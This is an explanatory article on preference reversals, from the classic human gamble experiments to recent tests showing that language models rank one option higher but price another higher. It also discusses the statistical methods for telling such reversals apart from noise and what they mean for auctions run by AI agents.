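# Preference reversals across prompts in language models, and what they mean for eliciting valuations from AI agents

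## What is a preference reversal, and why do auctions need stable valuations?

A preference reversal is a systematic change in which of two options someone ranks higher, caused by a change in the question that should not affect the ranking. Psychologists demonstrated the effect in people around 1970, using simple gambles. It now matters in practice for large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, because businesses use them as agents that recommend, price, buy and sell on someone's behalf.

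Suppose a small business uses a model to sort its sales leads. Lead A offers an 80% chance of a $300 job and lead B a 20% chance of a $1,200 job, so each is worth $240 on average. The owner asks which lead to call first, and the model recommends A. In a separate session, the owner asks for the lowest price at which the business should sell each lead to a competitor, and the model gives B the higher price. A cautious owner would favour A and a bold one B, but no single attitude to risk produces both answers. Several recent models have answered questions about gambles in this way.

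### Preferences, valuations and invariance

In economics, a preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. A valuation is the amount, usually in money, that an outcome is worth to someone. Auction theory usually connects the two by assuming quasi-linear utility, where the benefit of a purchase equals the item's value to the buyer minus the price. A buyer who values a painting at $500 and pays $350 gains $150.

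If a person has stable values v(A) and v(B) for two items, their choices and selling prices must agree. They take the item with the larger value if offered either for free. If they own A, selling it means giving up v(A) in exchange for the price, so the lowest price they would accept is v(A). Choosing A but pricing B higher would require v(A) to be both at least as large as v(B) and smaller than v(B), which is impossible. For a gamble or a sales lead, v is the guaranteed sum of money that the owner would find exactly as good as keeping it. That sum already reflects the owner's attitude to risk, so caution cannot explain a mismatch between choices and prices.

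The argument relies on v staying the same from one question to the next. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic splits this requirement into two assumptions: description invariance (the ranking should not depend on how someone describes the options) and procedure invariance (it should not depend on the method of asking). The sales leads example violates procedure invariance, because the options stayed the same and only the response format changed, from a choice to a price.

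Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes a well-known failure of description invariance, in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 having radiation, all live through treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same statistics as deaths: 10 of the surgery patients die during or just after surgery and 66 die within five years, while none of the radiation patients die during treatment and 78 die within five years. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

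### The gamble experiments

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic set out to produce reversals. Earlier work had suggested that people attend mostly to probabilities when choosing between gambles, and mostly to the sums of money when pricing one. If so, it should be possible to build pairs in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they paired a safe bet with a long shot of nearly the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

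In their first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 reversed at every opportunity, asking more for the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students rated their preferences as just as strong where they reversed as where they were consistent, so indifference does not explain the result. The problem was in the pricing, as students priced the safe bets about 7 cents below their average value and the long shots $3.56 above it.

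In a second experiment, participants stated the highest price they would pay to play each bet. Reversals were less common, though 46 of 66 participants still made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. Buying prices are a weaker test than selling prices. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, selling prices must agree with choices, but buying prices can disagree because paying for a bet lowers every amount the buyer can end up with.

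The third experiment gave 14 students long individual instructions, three passes through every question and real winnings. Eleven of them reversed at least sometimes. One student, whose answers Lichtenstein and Slovic printed with the transcript of a later interview, reversed in the same direction on all three passes. Each time, he chose a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the bet he had chosen at 400 every time, and the one he had turned down at 500, 650 and 550.

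The experimenters then tried to talk these participants out of their reversals, if necessary by walking them through a "money pump". A person who prices the long shot at 550 should be willing to buy it for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and then sell the safe bet for 400. They end up with no bet and 150 points fewer, and the cycle can begin again. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

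*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972; published in a journal in 1973) describes a version of the game at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people, seven of them professional dealers, played complete games with their own money. Players chose the safe bet over an attractive long shot 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put the higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put the higher price on the safe bet only 10% of the time. Some of the bets lost money on average, and players who chose the long shot from a pair of these usually priced it as the worse of the two. A simple love of gambling, or a habit of asking high prices, would have pushed the prices of these bets the other way.

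In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". By Slovic's account, they worked from a list of thirteen possible artefacts, including weak incentives, the order of the questions, a bargaining instinct, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They still found reversals, as did later teams who raised the stakes and laid the cash on the desk in front of the participant. In experiments in the early 1990s, a market setting with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally removed them.

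### Why a price and a choice come apart

A reversal could occur because a person's preferences run in a circle even when every comparison is direct, or because pricing and choosing give different answers about the same gamble, which is a failure of procedure invariance. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these two causes in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). Their idea was to offer someone a direct choice between a gamble and the price they had put on it. If the price was right, they should be indifferent, and if they take the money, they had overpriced the gamble. Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Circular preferences accounted for only 10% of them, and failures of procedure invariance for the other 90%. Overpricing of the long shot alone explained nearly two-thirds.

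The main explanation is that a question about price draws attention to payoffs. Because the price and the prize are both in dollars, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not getting it, but they adjust too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one, so people overprice the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman call the general principle scale compatibility, meaning that a feature of an option weighs more when it is in the same units as the answer.

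Slovic reviews several findings that support this. When researchers replaced cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Another study tracked which figures people looked at on a screen. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference. Reversals also occur without risk. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

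Attention to payoffs probably explains only some preference reversals. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, had people state a probability where earlier studies had asked for a sum of money. Reversals became less frequent, as the attention account predicts, and a model in which people choose partly at random could explain those that remained. They also found that people who made more errors within a task sometimes showed fewer reversals between tasks, so a low reversal rate does not prove sound judgement.

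### What an auction takes as input

The casino players had a financial reason to price their bets honestly. After a player named a selling price, a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise the player kept the bet and played it. A player who asked for too much could miss an offer worth taking, and one who asked for too little could sell the bet for less than it was worth to them. This rule removes any motive to misreport a value, assuming the player has one to report, but preference reversals still occurred under it.

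Auction design also relies on stable valuations. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports or actions into an allocation and payments. It is strategy-proof if each participant does best by reporting their true valuation, whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) uses this auction to test language models.

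Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 8. The winner pays the highest rival bid, so bidding 9, 10 or 50 wins the item for 8 and leaves a gain of 2. Bidding below 8 gains nothing. The bidder should still bid exactly 10, because the rival bid isn't known in advance. If it were 9.50, a bid of 9 would miss a gain of 0.50, and if it were 12, a bid of 50 would win the item at a loss of 2.

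| Bid (item worth 10) | Gain if the rival bids 8 | Gain if the rival bids 9.50 | Gain if the rival bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.50 | −2 |

A bidder who values an item at v and faces a highest rival bid of r gains v − r by winning and 0 by losing. Winning is worthwhile exactly when r is below v, and bidding v wins in those cases and no others, except possibly in a tie, where the gain is 0 either way. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this logic to auctions of many items. Matching procedures, such as those that assign students to schools, take rankings as input and need no money.

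All of this assumes that the bidder's value v is fixed before the auction begins. The proof shows that a bidder with a value of 10 should bid 10, but it doesn't cover a bidder whose value is 10 under one wording of the question and 7 under another.

### Whose valuation is it?

The meaning of an unstable answer depends on where the valuation is supposed to come from. Many experiments use assigned valuations, which the researcher writes into the prompt. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, an assigned role, a description of the options and the question. Zhu and colleagues draw a number between 0 and 49 for each bidder and state it in the prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the assigned value was 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and chose 90 once. A bid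 of 75 in that setting is a mistake in strategy or arithmetic, and anyone can measure the error because the true value is in the prompt.

Delegated valuations are ones that a model infers for a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace, the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for employees in its San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with $100 each, and Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style. If an employee would accept $20 for a lamp, the agent has to estimate that figure, and it misrepresents the employee if its estimate moves between $15 and $30 with the phrasing of its instructions. The gamble experiments complicate this, because the employee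 may well give one answer when choosing and another when pricing.

A model's estimated valuation can also change while its ranking of the options stays the same. *PriceBench* (2026) tested models as booking agents and varied the prompt, for instance by turning prose descriptions into structured records or adding a mild client persona. Format changed how decisively the models chose, and with it the dollar estimates of what they would pay, but not the direction of their preferences. This is not strictly a preference reversal, but it would still be a problem in an auction, which uses the dollar figure as its input.

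A model can also express valuations without a principal, and these are its own in the sense that nobody supplied them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for particular features from their choices between options, without telling them anything about a user. Paraphrasing the question made the estimates vary widely. Such estimates can't be checked against a number in the prompt or with a client, so if they change with the wording, it becomes doubtful that the model has any valuation of the feature.

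### Prompts, calls and chance

Researchers usually put each question to a model in a stateless call, which the model answers without memory of earlier queries. This complicates any comparison with the human experiments, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could at least try to recall what they had chosen an hour before. A model that prices two sales leads in a fresh call has no record of having recommended one of them unless someone puts that record into the prompt.

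Conflicting answers can also come from chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues ran their auctions at 0.5. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) used 0.7 because greedy decoding made the four copies of one model that set prices in its simulated markets behave identically. At settings like these, the same prompt can produce "call lead A" one time and "call lead B" the next. A single pair of conflicting answers about the two leads could therefore be an accident of sampling, so evidence of a reversal has to come from how often each answer appears when the prompts are run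 many times.

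## How is a reversal told apart from noise?

Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that a model ranks lead A above lead B under two different prompts. A reversal occurs when one probability is above one half and the other is below it, the difference is more than sampling error, and the change of prompt gives no reason to rank the leads differently. If the question is about prices, we use the probability that A gets the higher price.

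Under this definition, a model can become much less decisive without reversing. If it picks A 95% of the time under one prompt and 60% under another, the change of prompt has a large effect, but the model still picks A most of the time.

### Why ten calls prove little

An apparent reversal can be noise when each prompt is run only a few times. Suppose a researcher runs each of two prompts ten times, and the model picks A six times under the first and four times under the second. A model that picks A or B with equal probability under both prompts has a 38% chance of picking A six or more times out of ten, and the same chance of picking it four or fewer times. The two prompts therefore have a 28% chance of favoring different options. A researcher who compared 100 pairs of paraphrases this way would find about 28 "reversals" in a model with no preferences.

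A stricter test, which O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, apply to experiments on people, requires each share on its own to differ reliably from one half. For a share s based on n answers, they compute

z = (s − 0.5) / √(s(1 − s)/n)

The test rejects the hypothesis that both probabilities lie on the same side of one half only if the two shares fall on opposite sides and both values of z, ignoring the sign, exceed 1.645. Six out of ten gives a z of 0.65, which is far too low. The same 60–40 split would meet the threshold with about 65 calls per prompt. Eight out of ten also meets it, but the formula is rough for such small samples, and a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses 5.5% of the time.

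### Near-indifference and the first option on the list

More calls to the model reduce sampling error, but they can't show that a reversal is large enough to matter. With enough calls, even a drop from choosing an option 51% of the time to 49% would be statistically significant.

People also waver when two options are close. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which participants could repeatedly accept or refuse a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied in size. One participant never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents. In between, the acceptance rate rose steadily from 7% to 93%. Loomes and Pogrebna call the point where someone picks each option half the time "stochastic indifference". Near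 that point, a trivial influence can change which option the person picks.

A researcher can check whether a reversal comes from a near-tie by improving one of the options. If raising the pay for lead A's job from $300 to $310 makes the model choose A under both prompts, then the model preferred B by at most about $10 under the prompt where it chose B. If the job has to pay $600 before the two prompts agree, the reversal is a serious problem for anyone relying on the answers. Greedy decoding makes near-ties harder to spot. When the answer is a single word, a model that favours A by 51 to 49 under one prompt and B by 51 to 49 under another will answer "A" every time under the first prompt and "B" every time under the second.

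A habit of picking the first option can produce an even larger apparent reversal. If a model always does this, and one prompt lists A first while the other lists B first, A wins all ten trials under one prompt and none under the other. A researcher who had also changed the wording might blame the wording. This is still a failure of invariance, because list order shouldn't affect the ranking, but it has a different cause and remedy. Running both orders under each prompt separates the two effects. Researchers also need to look at the results for each order separately, because the average is about 50% whether the model has this habit or is indifferent. An indifferent model picks A about half the time in either order, whereas one that always picks the first option picks A every time it is listed first and never when it is listed second.

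### Which prompt changes should matter?

A change in ranking is a reversal only if the task has stayed the same. One way to check is to imagine an employer sending both versions of the request to a competent human assistant, and to ask whether the second version gives the assistant a reason to rank the options differently. It may do so by changing the facts about the options, the employer's goals or circumstances, or the purpose of the answer.

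If the business changes hands and the new owner needs $250 this week to pay wages, the assistant has a good reason to favour the 80% chance of a $300 job. A model that changes its ranking for this new principal is responding correctly. A paraphrase gives no such reason, and neither does replacing "an 80% chance of success" with "a 20% chance of failure", because the reader can work out either figure from the other. The same is true of the survival and mortality statistics in the lung cancer study. It is not true of a selling price and a buying price, which can properly differ.

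Personas are harder to classify, and the right classification depends on whose valuation the prompt asks for. Suppose a prompt begins "You are a cautious accountant".

- With an assigned valuation, the persona should make no difference. If the prompt states that an item is worth 10 to the bidder, an accountant and a gambler should both bid 10 in a second-price auction.
- With a delegated valuation, it matters what the sentence describes. If the principal is a cautious accountant, the model has learned something about the principal's attitude to risk, and its ranking may properly change. If the sentence only sets a style of writing, the ranking should stay put.
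- With the model's own valuation, the persona muddies the question. A new ranking could mean that the model has no stable preference, or that it is playing the accountant as instructed.

Tone raises a similar problem. Adding "please" gives an assistant no information about sales leads, but a panicked message in capital letters might be relevant, because an owner who is desperate for money could reasonably prefer the safer job. The researcher can state the deadline and the owner's finances in both versions so that the tone adds no information. It's best to settle such cases before running the prompts, because it's easy to think of a reason for almost any change of ranking afterwards.

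Tests also need some prompt changes that *should* alter the ranking. A model that recommends lead A whatever the prompt contains never reverses its ranking, but it also ignores the new owner's wage bill.

### Measuring disagreement between choices and prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic could match each student's choice with the same student's prices. When a model gives choices and prices in separate stateless calls, no price can be matched with a particular choice, so a researcher has to work with the share of calls that give each answer.

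Let p be the share of choice calls in which the model picks A. Let q be the share of price comparisons in which A gets the higher price, counting a tie as half. To find q, the researcher compares every price for A with every price for B. Now take a choice and a price comparison at random. They disagree if the model chose A but priced B higher, which has probability p(1 − q), or if it chose B but priced A higher, which has probability (1 − p)q. Adding these gives the inconsistency rate:

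p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If the model chooses A 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, and its choices and prices are independent, they disagree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. A positive correlation between choices and prices would lower this rate, but not below 0.45. Out of 100 pairs of answers, the model chooses A in 80 and prices A higher in only 35, so in at least 45 it chooses A but prices B higher. In general, the minimum rate is |p − q|, where p is the share of pairs in which the model chooses A and q is the share in which it prices A higher.

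| p (chooses A) | q (prices A higher) | Inconsistency rate | Least possible disagreement | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.35 | No |

These rows treat the shares as exact probabilities. The inconsistency rate in the second row is high, but tossing a coin for every answer would produce the same rate, so the row shows no sign that choosing and pricing favour different leads. In the last row, choosing and pricing clearly give different results, but A is the favourite in both.

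The gap also measures how far one kind of disagreement outnumbers the other, since subtracting the second kind from the first gives p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q. As Braga explains in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, a more common way of showing this imbalance can mislead. Many studies report how often people reverse after choosing the safe bet, and how often after choosing the long shot. In the casino experiment, those figures were 81% and 10%. But in the third row of the table, if choices and prices are again independent, the model prices B higher 80% of the time after choosing A, and prices A higher only 20% of the time after choosing B. That looks like a strong bias, even though the two kinds of disagreement are equally common overall, at 16% each.

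Sampling error also tends to make the gap positive even when the true gap is zero. If each share comes from ten independent fair coin tosses, the gap averages about 0.18. With few calls, a positive gap means little without a statistical test or a margin of error.

Even a real gap can come from random variation in preferences. Braga considers a person who has several sets of preferences and draws one at random for each answer. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 under one set, while A is worth 3 and B is worth 4 under another. B is worth more under both, so the person never chooses A. But if they price the options separately, they will sometimes use the second set to price A at 3 and the first to price B at 2. If both sets are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time, so p is 0 and q is 0.25.

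Braga proves that under expected utility theory, this process can push q down almost to p²/2. For p = 0.8 the limit is 0.32, so the example with q = 0.35 is barely possible, but it would require very strange preferences. When Braga simulated more plausible attitudes to risk, using bets like those in the best-known experiments, p and q always stayed within 20 percentage points of each other, so this process can't easily explain the example's gap of 45 points.

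A language model might well behave like Braga's imaginary person, reasoning cautiously in one call and going by average winnings in the next. Asking for both prices in the same call would be a useful check, because the model could then use the same reasoning for both.

### How much can noise explain in people?

In their 1971 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic considered and rejected an error model in which everyone truly prefers one bet but sometimes chooses the other and sometimes prices the two in the wrong order. Braga points out that they tested only the special case in which true preferences split evenly between the two bets. Braga then fitted the model to the data, and it still failed for all three experiments. Even the best fit was implausible, because it required people to choose the bet they liked less between 37% and 46% of the time but never price the bets in the wrong order.

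O'Donoghue and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which a person has one stable value for a gamble but makes different random errors when choosing and when pricing. Suppose a gamble is worth $10 to someone, and the alternative is a guaranteed $12. They should take the money and price the gamble below $12. An error changes either answer only if it adds more than $2 to the gamble's apparent value. If errors are symmetric, so that overestimates are as likely as underestimates of the same size, this happens less than half the time in each task, so the person will usually take the money and usually name a price below $12.

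The two frequencies can differ even when the preference is perfectly stable. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $8 for choices and $2 for prices, the person takes the money 60% of the time and prices the gamble below $12 84% of the time. But if the preference is stable and errors are symmetric, the two probabilities cannot fall on opposite sides of one half, which is why the definition of a reversal uses one half as the dividing line.

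The argument holds if the errors in each task are as likely to be too high as too low, whatever their size. The errors need not be symmetric, and in prices they may not be. Someone unsure what a 25% chance of £50 is worth can name a very high figure without being obviously wrong, but no sensible price for an 80% chance of £12 exceeds £12. Loomes and Pogrebna trace this idea to work from 1986.

A group's averages can fall on opposite sides of one half in the two tasks even if no individual's do. In a group of 100, for example, 60 people might prefer A, always choose it, and price it higher 60% of the time, while the other 40 prefer B, choose A 40% of the time, and never price A higher. Each person stays on the same side of one half in both tasks, but the group chooses A 76% of the time and prices it higher only 36% of the time. Pooling several language models, or many pairs of gambles, could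 produce the same apparent reversal, so each model and each pair needs its own p and q. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that testing individuals would take many repeated answers from each, which experiments on people almost never collect. Repeated answers are easier to get from a model, because a researcher can run the prompt again.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their tests to 323 past experiments. In 72% of them, the share of people who chose the safer option was higher than the share whose valuations favored it. The usual test, which looks for any difference between the two shares, found a significant one in 67%. But the shares fell on opposite sides of one half in only 45% of the experiments, and significantly so in 20%. That 20% counts against stable preferences only if preferences are symmetrically distributed across the group and unrelated to the size of people's errors. Without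 those two assumptions, the figure drops to 3%.

The other experiments may still have involved unstable preferences, because group averages are a weak way of detecting instability. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data from two recent studies that recorded choices and valuations by the same people. They sorted the data into 84 groups of related questions and assumed that preferences and errors both follow bell curves. This time, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were stable in about 80% of the groups. But choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest, so the differences had no consistent direction. Some rejections may be due to the bell-curve assumption, since the valuations were noticeably lopsided.

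Noise can even produce the classic pattern of choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher. Blavatskyy, in *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice*, presents a model in which partly random choice produces systematic reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna illustrate this with 100 identical people who are indifferent between a safe bet and a long shot. When offered a certain sum slightly better than both, they still choose the long shot over the sum 27% of the time, but the safe bet over the sum only 7% of the time, because their judgement of the long shot is less precise. Out of 100 sets of choices, 12 or 13 will form a circle in the direction of the classic reversal, and only two or three in the other direction. This imbalance would be statistically significant on a standard test.

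To test whether noise explains observed reversals, Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people answer the same questions repeatedly. The safe bet was an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of guaranteed sums, so that the researchers could estimate the sum at which each person was indifferent. Participants also stated a value for each bet four times, using a slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention buying, selling or prices.

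When Loomes and Pogrebna used the values inferred from repeated choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the classic direction. When they used each person's median stated value, 118 did, 117 of them in the classic direction. Taking the median of several answers should reduce random error, so most of these reversals should have disappeared if noise had caused them. Instead, 85 people gave the long shot a median value above £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times. On average, participants stated a value of £18.32 for the long shot, while their choices implied £6.55. For the safe bet, the averages were £8.87 stated and £8.18 implied.

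The stated values were far from random. People who gave a high value to one long shot nearly always gave a high value to another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But the correlation between a person's stated value for the main long shot and the value inferred from their choices was only 0.17. Similarly, Collins and James found that people who answered erratically under one procedure tended to do so under another, but their apparent attitude to risk did not carry over. If a language model's choices and prices differ in this way, asking each question many times and taking the median will give steadier answers but will not remove the reversal.

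## Do models choose one option and price the other higher?

They often do, at least with gambles like those in the human experiments. In 2026, an experimenter repeated Lichtenstein and Slovic's comparison on four language models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each of the 28 pairs of gambles had a safe bet and a long shot, with top prizes ranging from about $10 to $33. In some pairs the two bets had nearly the same average value, and in others one bet's was modestly higher.

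For each pair, the experimenter asked the model three questions in separate stateless calls: which bet it preferred, what it would sell the safe bet for, and what it would sell the long shot for. The experimenter asked each question ten times and used eight further pairs as a check. Four models were tested with three prompt formats, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings each provider offered. These settings control how much a model works through a problem before answering. The experiment took 25,920 calls in total.

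The main prompt format gave probabilities as decimals, and another gave them as fractions in bullet points. A third kept the decimals but worded the choice in terms of ownership, because a selling price implies ownership of the bet and an ordinary choice does not. The figures below are for the main format.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
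| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

### What more reasoning changed

The classic direction was four times as common as the opposite one at the lowest setting and nearly five times as common at the highest. Random answers would produce an inconsistency rate about as high as 48.4%, but would split the disagreements evenly between the two directions.

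Subtracting the disagreements in one direction from those in the other gives the average gap between choices and prices. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safe bet 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher, and at the highest setting the gap was 20 points. With only ten calls per question, sampling error inflates the estimate of the least possible disagreement, but not these average gaps, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Braga's simulations, random switching between plausible attitudes to risk never produced a gap as large as 29 points, though those simulations used other bets.

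More reasoning cut the inconsistency rate by 17.7 points. Most of that drop, 10.6 points, came from steadier answers, which reduced the disagreement that depends on which choice is compared with which price. The other 7.1 points came from choices and prices moving closer together, which lowered the minimum possible disagreement. At the highest reasoning setting, 27.1 of the remaining 30.7 points would remain even under the most favourable pairing of choices with prices, so steadier answers could reduce the inconsistency only a little further.

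These averages do not show how many pairs had a full reversal, because even a large gap can leave both probabilities on the same side of one half.

All four models became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.7 improved most and GPT-5.5 least. The cause is uncertain, because a provider's reasoning setting can change several things at once. Visible answers grew from an average of 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 452, so writing more might have caused the improvement. But Gemini became more consistent even though its visible answers got slightly shorter, from 52 tokens to 48.

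### Why the models might disagree with themselves

In the eight check pairs, one bet was plainly better than the other, as a 70% chance of $12 is better than a 60% chance of $10. The models' choices and prices rarely disagreed on these pairs. The models can therefore compare gambles and price them in the right order when the answer doesn't depend on how much weight they give to probability and payoff. Their choices and prices disagreed more often when one bet had the higher probability and the other had the larger payoff.

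This fits the main explanation for reversals in people, that a question about price draws attention to the prize. It also fits a simpler account, in which a model chooses cautiously but prices bets by their average winnings. For example, an 80% chance of $10 is worth $8.00 on average, and a 30% chance of $28 is worth $8.40. A cautious chooser takes the first bet, but someone pricing by averages asks 40 cents more for the second. The prices could help separate these accounts. If attention to the prize raises prices, the models should price long shots well above their average value, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did.

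The models may also have recognised the task and reproduced a pattern from their training, since accounts of preference reversals are common in the kind of text that models learn from. The experimenter proposed testing this with gambles that look less like the famous ones.

Some mundane explanations for the result are unlikely. The experimenter registered the plan in advance and showed each bet first exactly half the time. No model refused outright to answer, and only nine answers were unreadable. The experimenter treated prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, so small rounding differences did not count as preferences.

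The biggest limitation is that the experiment collected choices and prices in separate calls. It shows that choosing and pricing produce different patterns of answers, but not that a model would contradict itself within one conversation. The model might adjust its prices to match its earlier choice if that choice were in the prompt. Disagreement between separate calls still matters for a business that sends ranking and pricing requests separately.

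### Asking for dollar valuations of ordinary goods

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, which are more like most purchases than casino bets are. Each prompt included one of three short descriptions of what a user wanted from that type of good, such as a low fare or a short trip, so these were delegated valuations.

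The researchers asked two kinds of question. In one, they described a single item without a price and asked for the most the user would pay for it. In the other, they described two items with their listed prices and asked how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between the two offers. An answer of +$15 means the second offer is better by $15, because its price could rise by that much before the user stopped preferring it, and −$15 means the first offer is better by the same amount.

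If the model has one stable value for each item, and the benefit of buying is that value minus the price, all these answers must be consistent with one another. Ford and colleagues tested this in two ways.

**The path test** checks whether a model's direct comparison of two options matches the sum of smaller comparisons between them. Suppose apartment B is larger than apartment A, and apartment C is larger still. If the model rates B a better offer than A by $60, and C a better offer than B by $50, it should rate C better than A by $110. If it puts the difference at $80 when it compares A and C directly, the two results differ by $30.

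The valuation test compares a direct answer with the difference between two separate valuations. Suppose two hotel rooms are listed at $200 and $250. When asked about each room separately, the model values the first at $300 and the second at $330.

- The first room offers a benefit of $300 − $200 = $100.
- The second offers a benefit of $330 − $250 = $80.
- According to the separate valuations, the first room is better by $20.
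- Asked to compare the two offers directly, the model answers that the second is better by $15.

The two methods give results that differ by $35, and they rank different rooms first. A program that booked the room with the larger calculated benefit would pick the first room, while one that used the direct comparison would pick the second. If the direct answer had been that the first room was better by $5, the results would have differed by $15, but both methods would have ranked the same room first.

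### Telling disagreement from a reversal

Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers. They counted a disagreement when the difference between the two methods was larger than its margin of error, using 95% confidence intervals. A "supported reversal" also required the two methods to favour different offers, each by more than its own margin of error.

Whether the hotel example qualifies as a supported reversal depends on how much the answers vary. If the answers to each question have a standard deviation of $25, the margin of error is about $18 for the $20 preference and $13 for the $15 preference. Both preferences exceed their margins, so the reversal is supported. If the standard deviation is $35, the margins grow to $25 and $18, and neither preference can be distinguished from zero. The $35 disagreement still can be, because its margin is $31.

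The table gives the results for 96 path comparisons and 48 valuation comparisons per model.

| Model | Path test: disagreements | Path test: supported reversals | Valuation test: disagreements | Valuation test: supported reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
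| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The models' valuations often changed when the researchers changed the type of question, but the models seldom switched which offer they favoured. GPT-5.5's valuations differed between the two methods in all 18 flight comparisons, but it favoured different flights in only one.

There were 19 supported reversals in the 288 comparisons of the valuation test. Chance would produce one about once in 800 comparisons if a model were indifferent on both questions, and up to about once in 40 if it had a strong preference on one and were indifferent on the other. A single reversal in 48 comparisons, as with GPT-5.5 and Qwen, is therefore weak evidence. The six for Claude Opus 4.8 and five for Llama are harder to attribute to chance.

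Qwen's low disagreement rates do not mean that its valuations were especially consistent. Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of item values that best reproduced all of a model's answers. For the apartment descriptions that stressed low rent, the best set typically missed Qwen's average answers by $67, compared with $35 for GPT-5.5. Yet only the $35 miss was statistically significant. The test compares each miss with the variation in a model's answers, so a miss of a given size is less likely to be significant when the answers are erratic.

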